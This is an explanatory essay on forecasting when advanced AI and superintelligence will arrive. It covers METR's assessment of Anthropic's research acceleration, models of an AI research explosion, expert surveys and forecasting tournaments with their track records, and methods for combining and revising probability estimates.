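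A critic who reran these simulations found that changing the starting horizon from four hours to 15 milliseconds hardly affected the arrival date. One of the model's developers replied that across the whole model, medians for different starting points still ranged from 2027 to 2035, but agreed that the model behaved unreasonably in some ways at very short horizons. Critics also complained of double counting, because the model assumed both that the horizon trend would accelerate and that AI would speed up research. The recent acceleration in METR's data could support either assumption, but not both in full.

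The criticism showed that an assumption most readers never saw determined much of what they would have attributed to data. It did not show that the forecast was too early. AI Futures Project later replaced the model, and its median date for full automation of coding became three to five years later. Most of that change came from better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less came from new evidence about AI.

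The replacement model then erred in the other direction. As late as August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version, the fastest of the three, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a speedup of that size, so they moved their forecasts earlier.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

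METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, and they held about 15 interviews with employees. They saw internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, along with test scores for unreleased models. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

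METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
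|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

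Including unreleased models makes a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models continue the faster trend. METR's access to them is valuable because public data could have hidden the acceleration.

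"Twice as fast" here means twice as many points per year. As on other capability scales, the points may not represent equal amounts of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work, because most of the tests have clear right answers.

METR also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is consistent with the 1.7-fold speed-up that surprised the AI Futures Project.

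The evidence for the 80 percent figure is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the figure. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they conceal. Readers can examine the measurement of faster progress, but they have to rely largely on METR's judgement about its cause. In a companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

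### How much faster the researchers would have to be

One way to test the 80 percent figure is to work out what it implies about individual researchers. Cotra started from the doubling in the pace of overall progress. AI capability depends on both training compute and software, so if the growth of training compute did not speed up, software improvement must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps by 2.5 to 3. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.

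Software improvement depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments stays on its old trend, making software improve 2 to 3 times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas, so the necessary labour speed-up by October was perhaps 10 times, as if researchers did ten days of work each day. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 12 times.

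In July, Kwa had estimated a lower figure from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Contributors there were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model implies that their total output was multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. With Greenblatt's weights, that would make research and development as a whole about 1.8 times as fast.

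Surprisingly, the estimate of 2.8 hardly changes whether the model treats coding and other research work as substitutes or as moderate complements. It is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, the estimate falls to about 2. Researchers may also be using AI to produce tools that add little to their research and that they would never have written by hand.

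The staff polls are weaker evidence. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Inexperience with AI tools partly explains that mistake. Anthropic's staff are experienced with these tools, but people still find it hard to judge their own speed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculated that under Greenblatt's model, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 91 percent of its computing power for experiments, or 98 percent of its researchers, to losing its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its headcount.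 Under the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

This comparison is persuasive evidence against the larger self-reports, but it overstates the gap. The OpenAI researchers compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so their answers leave out whatever speed-up GPT-5.2 had provided. They also work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be slightly higher than 1.3.

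Tadepalli also argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that some of the acceleration may have come from more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the earlier trend would predict, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The extra compute would also have been a sensible investment, because experiments become more valuable when researchers have more ideas to test. When Tadepalli accounted for experiment compute, AI's share of the acceleration fell below 50 percent.

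Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If AI made the researchers more productive and Anthropic bought them more chips for that reason, AI also indirectly caused the gain from those chips. But a software explosion is a feedback loop on fixed hardware, so it would not include that gain. Tadepalli's objection therefore matters more for predicting a software explosion than for explaining the past year. Anthropic's records of how it used its chips could settle how much each factor contributed, but outsiders don't have them.

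Google DeepMind's progress may be evidence against the importance of AI's help in AI research. Its new models had caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic by November, although Tadepalli and others had assumed that its internal AI was weaker. Catching up with weaker internal AI should have been difficult if AI's help now determined which company leads. But DeepMind's internal models may have been better than outsiders thought.

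### Earlier automation and a self-sustaining explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even if computing power stays fixed. People tend to draw these two conclusions together.

Automation can greatly speed up progress without starting an explosion. Suppose that *λ* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.6, which is an unfavourable case, and that software has been doubling every year. Full automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, and from then on effort grows only as the software improves. Progress immediately becomes 2.5 times as fast, then gradually slows. It returns to its old pace after a little over four years, by which time the software has improved a hundredfold. Without automation,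 that improvement would have taken more than six and a half years.

To judge whether an explosion is likely, Davidson examines each link in the loop:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** The labour that AI supplied grew much faster than Davidson had expected from two years' worth of progress on the capability index, so this link looks much stronger than before.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that additional labour barely helps. It does not count against the more moderate view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks this link is only slightly stronger.
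- **From more effort to better AI.** Some of the progress in late 2025 apparently came from improvements being easier to find than expected, so this link looks a bit stronger too.

These judgements partly depend on one another. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much additional labour, as Tadepalli does, has to explain the faster progress some other way. Each unit of effort may now achieve more, which would also strengthen the loop. Or the company may have hired more people and bought more chips for experiments, which would not strengthen it. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an explosion "could still go either way."

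### From automated research to superintelligence

Even an explosion in AI research might not produce superintelligence. A SAR only has to surpass people at improving AI, whereas TED-AI and superintelligence have to surpass them at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Model, more progress of the same kind leads from SAR to TED-AI, although AI Futures Project describes the model's conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

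Tadepalli argues that this is the step that people with longer timelines dispute, and that METR's assessment contains no evidence about it. AI research is done on computers and often produces results that are easy to score, but in other fields someone may first have to collect the data. To plan treatments for chronic back pain better than the best doctors, an AI may need data on how patients felt a year later, and running the training software a thousand times faster would not shorten that year.

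A superhuman AI researcher might overcome a shortage of data by inventing ways to learn from much less of it, as people do when they master a profession from a few years of experience, or by improving the simulations and records that other AI systems learn from. Nobody has shown that either would be enough, and the answer probably differs between fields. AI might surpass the best mathematicians years before it surpasses the best diplomats, because diplomats see the results of their decisions slowly and never see what would have happened otherwise.

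The AI Futures Project's model allows for a long delay between an Automated Coder and superintelligence. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, it gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within one year of an Automated Coder and a 43 percent chance within three. Lifland raised the three-year figure to 60 percent by judgement, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip-making and the rest of the economy. Those effects could supply the extra hardware that a stalled software explosion would need, but building factories takes longer than improving code.

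## Expert surveys, forecasting crowds and their track records

Forecasters who model AI research have to guess several of their inputs, such as how fast AI's research taste improves. Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms collect guesses from hundreds or thousands of people instead of a few. They also leave a dated record, so anyone can compare older answers with what happened.

### Surveys of AI researchers

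The dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. The team ran the survey in October 2023 and offered $50 for a response. Their invitations reached about 18,500 people, of whom 2,778 (15 percent) replied. A journal published the results in 2025.

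Each person answered only some of the questions, and 1,714 people gave three points on a probability curve for high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

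The 50 percent figure for 2047 is an average of the researchers' probabilities, not the share of researchers who expected such machines by then. If two out of five researchers are certain the machines will arrive by 2047 and the other three give it a 17 percent chance, the average is about 50 percent, even though most of the group thinks it unlikely.

Grace and colleagues also asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of that point, and 60 percent within 30 years. Typical respondents therefore thought superintelligence more likely than not, but expected it to take decades. They considered the argument for an intelligence explosion about as likely to be right as wrong. These answers had hardly changed since 2016, even though the forecast date for high-level machine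 intelligence had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year.

Expected arrival dates sometimes move later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included people who had also answered in 2016. As a group, they had moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. Researchers new to the survey gave 2060.

In December 2024, AI Impacts followed up its 2023 survey with another of more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, compared with about 2050 a year earlier.

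### How wording changes the answers

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to defend as a prediction. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. The gap has existed since the first survey in the series, in 2016, when respondents expected full automation in 122 years (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

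Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out several differences between the questions. They told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption when asking about tasks, but not when asking about full automation. Before asking about full automation, they had people consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that machines can't do may find complete automation harder to imagine. Some people may also have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

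Forecasts even depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Answers to the first version put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, in 2040, while answers to the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

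The choice of format therefore moved the date by more than the 13-year difference between the 2022 and 2023 results. But wording did not cause the change between those surveys. Grace and colleagues kept the questions the same, and even the format that produced later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined result of 37 years in 2022. Surveys like this are more useful for tracking how opinion changes than for choosing a date.

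### Who counts as an expert and who replies

AI researchers know the technology, but a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive also depends on investment, chip supplies and politics. Grace and colleagues warn that the AI researchers they surveyed have no unusual skill at forecasting. Leaders of AI companies have seen unreleased models and know their own spending plans, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade.

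Results can depend on which part of the field a survey reaches. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an earlier survey in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 came from the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and this group was the most likely to respond. People who have chosen to work on general intelligence probably think it more achievable than colleagues who work on tasks such as reading mammograms.

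Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

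The survey's response rate was 15 percent, so the people who did not reply could have shifted the average date a great deal. If their dates would have been ten years later on average, the average for everyone invited would be eight and a half years later than the survey's. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. They also looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

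### Panels, tournaments and open platforms

A one-off survey gives people a few minutes per question and no reason to be careful. The Forecasting Research Institute, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock works, tries to do better with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations answer questions every month. They spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write out their reasons.

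The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, so called because they were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. Most ranked in the top 2 percent of participants in a tournament run for American intelligence agencies.

Computer scientists, economists and other experts on the panel differ little as groups, but individual experts within each group disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the total spread in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

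The panel's most direct forecast of AGI dates from April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047.

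The experts' answers imply that AGI becomes as likely as not around 2057. Their date of 2050 is earlier because it assumes that the panel agrees before 2100. They put the chance of that agreement at 80 percent, so an overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent. The experts gave 2050 for a conditional chance of 50 percent and 2065 for 75 percent, which puts 62.5 percent around 2057 if the chance rises evenly between those dates. By the same reasoning, the overall chance by 2039 is about 20 percent. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different people.

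On average, the same experts gave an 11 percent chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be on the scale of the rise of humans, the comparison Vinge used for the Singularity. They answered six months before METR published the assessment of Anthropic that persuaded Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

Even specialists can misread a forecast, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, and the first version of the report presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 25 percent for rapid if they expect a quarter of the panel to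 choose it wrongly. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier tested whether debate would bring forecasters closer to agreement. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists debated threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and competed in teams for prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce agreed estimates, but the two groups did not converge.

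This result is evidence against the idea that people disagree about AI mainly because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The participants had months to exchange arguments and a financial incentive to be accurate, but they still disagreed. Different priors may explain the remaining disagreement.

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, which combines the entries into a community prediction. Sarma and colleagues report that the community's expected date for AGI has moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even under definitions that require robotics.

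The number of forecasters behind a community prediction varies greatly. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gives a 40 percent chance, based on 225 forecasters in late 2024, that AI will solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. By mid-2026, the median in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. Metaculus presents both as the community's view, though two or three new forecasters could noticeably change the second.

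### Forecasts that came too soon

People have been predicting human-level AI for so long that many of the predicted dates have passed. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. More than a third said it was roughly 15 to 25 years away. A date that near can interest an audience, but few people will remember the prediction when the date arrives.

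The predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's study were not a random sample, and people with startling predictions are more likely to publish them and to get noticed. Armstrong and Sotala also had to turn vague statements into single dates. Their best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was mistaken. AI Impacts found that they had misread a spreadsheet column showing how people arrived at their predictions as one showing who was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

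The finding that people tend to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead still holds, but it is a weak reason to reject a new forecast. If people always predict AI in twenty years, their predictions will be wrong for decades before one is right. The pattern suggests that many predictors had little evidence about the date, but a forecaster today may have more.

More recent forecasts have also predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five predictions whose deadlines have passed, four of which were wrong. They include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the boldest predictions, so its 20 percent success rate is a poor guide to forecasts in general.

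### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of specific AI achievements have recently erred in the other direction. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results on four AI questions with the probabilities that participants had given them in 2022:

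| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes are closely related. Someone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would get all four wrong, so the table shows something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Only if the outcomes were independent could we multiply the probabilities to get the chance that all four would happen, which would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 using the experts'.

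The participants underestimated change in some areas but overestimated it in green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

However, neither group beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians were still no more accurate than trend extension. A forecaster who departs from a measured trend in AI therefore needs a specific reason.

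Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI to score 75 percent by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. Todd, a member of the panel, reports that AI reached 94 percent in September 2026. He had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts.

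Todd examined several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger counts similar predictions as failures, including the prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. A forecast that comes true six months late is wrong on a pass-or-fail test, but it may be closer than one that predicted the event years too late.

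Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged test scores. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 percent to 4 percent takes as long as one from 10 to 20, so early gains can look negligible.

Todd's comparison covers a short period of unusually fast progress, so it would have favoured anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. It also includes a forecast that most people got right, which was that AI would have no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

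Cotra's forecast of January 14, 2026 can be tested more fairly because it included a range. The longest time horizon measured by then was about five hours. The forecast gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

This was only half of Cotra's median, but ten months remained. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, 12 hours in February would grow to about 32 hours by December. In March, Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

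METR's November figure of about 40 hours, or one working week, is at the top of Cotra's original January range and well below the revised March forecast. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then. By this measure, the January forecast was somewhat slow, and the March correction may have gone too far. An outcome near the 80th percentile doesn't count much against the January forecast, because one outcome in five should fall above that point.

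The LEAP panel underestimated the same trend. In the survey that ended on May 11, 2026, the median expert expected the best time horizon at 80 percent success to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On May 8, METR had already published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at the same success rate was 2030. Going from the Mythos figure to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at the old rate.

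### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2040

In August and September 2025, LEAP panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The experts disagreed sharply about 2040, with a quarter giving 81 percent or more and a quarter giving 30 percent or less.

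In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof. Todd reports that OpenAI had published an AI solution to another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September.

The question still can't be settled because of how it is worded. It requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. If AI only assisted, a majority of a five-mathematician panel must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have made that contribution without AI.

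In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years after publication, and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave only a 2 percent chance for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

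If a journal published the Riemann proof in January 2027, the institute could recognise it in January 2029 at the earliest. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "No", even though AI proved the hypothesis in 2026. The institute awarded its one earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years after publication. A similar delay would make the 2030 question resolve as "No" too, and only the 2040 question leaves plenty of time.

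Other forecasts concerned nearly the same achievement:

| Who answered | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Even odds by about 2050 |
| AI researchers, newer wave | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | Mid-2026 | Median of December 2035 |

The forecasts had different conditions. The researchers estimated when a well-funded laboratory could build such a system, while Metaculus requires an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed publication, so a proof guided by a mathematician may not count. But all four groups expected the wait to be longer than it was, and the differences in wording explain only part of the error.

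If the 2040 question resolves as "Yes", a person who trusted the two groups of experts equally beforehand should then favor the optimistic group by 81 to 30. That raises the chance that the optimists had the better view from 50 percent to about 73 percent. The update is modest because the other group had also given "Yes" a 30 percent chance.

The experts' written reasons help us judge their forecasts more precisely than the numbers alone. Some with low forecasts argued that current AI could not produce the deep conceptual breakthroughs these problems need. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against that view. Others gave low numbers for 2027 and 2030 because of the Clay Institute's two-year rule, and they may have been exactly right. A scoring rule based only on the numbers would give the same score to two experts who wrote "10 percent by 2030" for these different reasons.

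### From short questions to long ones

A good record on similar questions is the main reason to trust one forecaster more than another. Tetlock's research supports this for short-term questions with clear answers. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analysed about 28,000 predictions by 284 political and economic experts and found that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. In later forecasting tournaments, some people did much better, and the best forecasters in one year tended to stay among the best in the next. But most of the tournament questions had answers within about a year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock saw no evidence that anyone can predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from very obvious ones.

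The skills that win forecasting tournaments may not help much with predicting superintelligence. Mayland arrived at 2 percent by reading the prize rules, which took care and persistence but no view about how clever AI would become. Forecasters also usually do well over a few months by assuming that things will stay roughly as they are. That assumption would mislead them about a rare change that transforms everything, and they have little chance to learn this from a tournament with few such changes.

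Small errors also grow the further ahead a forecast extends. Suppose one forecaster thinks that time horizons double every four months and another thinks every five. After a year, their predictions differ by a factor of 1.5, which is hard to detect with measurements as uncertain as METR's, so both could do equally well in a one-year tournament. After five years, their predictions differ by a factor of eight.

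Forecasts are hard to score when the question is vague. An evaluator can look up whether AI has reached 75 percent on FrontierMath, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence, and the LEAP panel's AGI question relies on a vote among panelists. A forecaster's record on benchmark questions doesn't show how well they can predict the way people will apply a disputed word.

Long-range forecasting can sometimes work. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some looking as far as 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Nuclear programmes take years and leave traces, so experts can see how far a country has got. The study supports long-range forecasts where experts can see the remaining steps, but researchers disagree about whether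 experts can do so for superintelligence.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well participants had done on the 38 settled short-run questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The more accurate forecasters therefore did not consistently take either side of the argument about AI.

Nobody can yet score the long-range forecasts, so this result doesn't show that short-run accuracy is useless for making them. The groups in the tournament were also so similar in accuracy that a real link could have been hard to find.

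More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. In one, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1 percent and domain experts 9 percent. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, there will be hardly any reason to prefer one group to the other, since the superforecasters gave that outcome 99 percent and the experts 91 percent.

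## Combining estimates and revising them

No forecaster yet has a track record that justifies trusting them over others about when superintelligence will arrive, so many people combine several forecasts and revise the result as evidence comes in. The arithmetic for both is simple, but it is hard to judge how far the forecasts depend on the same evidence and how much weight to give a new measurement.

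### Two ways to average

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI by a certain year at 2, 10 and 50 percent. The simplest way to pool them is to average the probabilities, which gives 20.7 percent.

Another way is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the three forecasts become 1/49, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/441, and the cube root of that, the geometric mean, is about 0.131. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.131/1.131, or 11.6 percent.

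The two methods differ mainly in how they treat extreme forecasts. If the lowest forecast drops from 2 percent to 0.02 percent, the average of probabilities barely moves, from 20.7 to 20.0 percent, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 11.6 to 2.7 percent. Such a large fall is sensible if the sceptic knows something the others don't, such as that the laboratory is about to close, but dangerous if the sceptic has only trusted the result of a calculation, because one person's mistake then outweighs the other two forecasts.

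Averaging probabilities is exactly right when one forecaster has the correct model and nobody knows which. Suppose the forecaster at 50 percent assumes that automated research will accelerate itself, the one at 10 percent assumes that the present trend will continue, and the one at 2 percent assumes that chips will run short. If exactly one of these assumptions is true and all three are equally likely, the chance of AGI is the average, 20.7 percent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this method for someone who cannot tell which of two experts to trust, one at 1 percent and the other at 10. The average there is 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2 percent.

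In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods of combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 forecasters had answered, and the geometric mean beat both the average and the median. It also did slightly better than the average on some 850 resolved Metaculus questions, though giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy about twice as much as switching methods. People more often disagree about which model of superintelligence is right, so the plain average seems safer here, especially when one forecast is close to zero.

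People can combine whole timelines by averaging, for each year, the forecasters' probabilities that AGI will have arrived by then. This differs from averaging their median dates. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 2028 and is 90 percent sure of AGI by 2032, while another has a median of 2060 and gives only a 10 percent chance by 2032. The average of the medians is 2044, but the averaged probability reaches 50 percent in 2032.

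### Forecasts that share evidence

Neither method accounts for whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and two forecasters each find evidence that triples the odds. Both now give 25 percent, and so does either average. If their evidence was unrelated, someone who knew about both pieces would triple the odds twice and reach 50 percent. If they both read the same article, that person would triple the odds only once and reach 25 percent.

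Forecasts are usually only partly independent. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a pairwise correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.6, five estimates are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two.

For example, AI Futures Project gave four reasons in April 2026 for moving Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Three came from METR's time horizons: METR had revised its tasks, new models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The fourth was that Claude Opus 4.6, one of those new models, had impressed Kokotajlo enough to lower the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder. If METR's tasks exaggerate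 how useful AI is in real work, at least three of the four reasons weaken together.

Models built on the same framework overlap in the same way. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in April 2025 two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because the framework they shared might be poor or leave something out. In January 2026 Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project calls this step intuition and considers it unavoidable. Outsiders can't easily check it, but trusting the model completely would also be a judgement, and probably a worse one.

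### Revising a probability

When new evidence arrives, Bayes' theorem gives the change in the odds of a hypothesis:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio.

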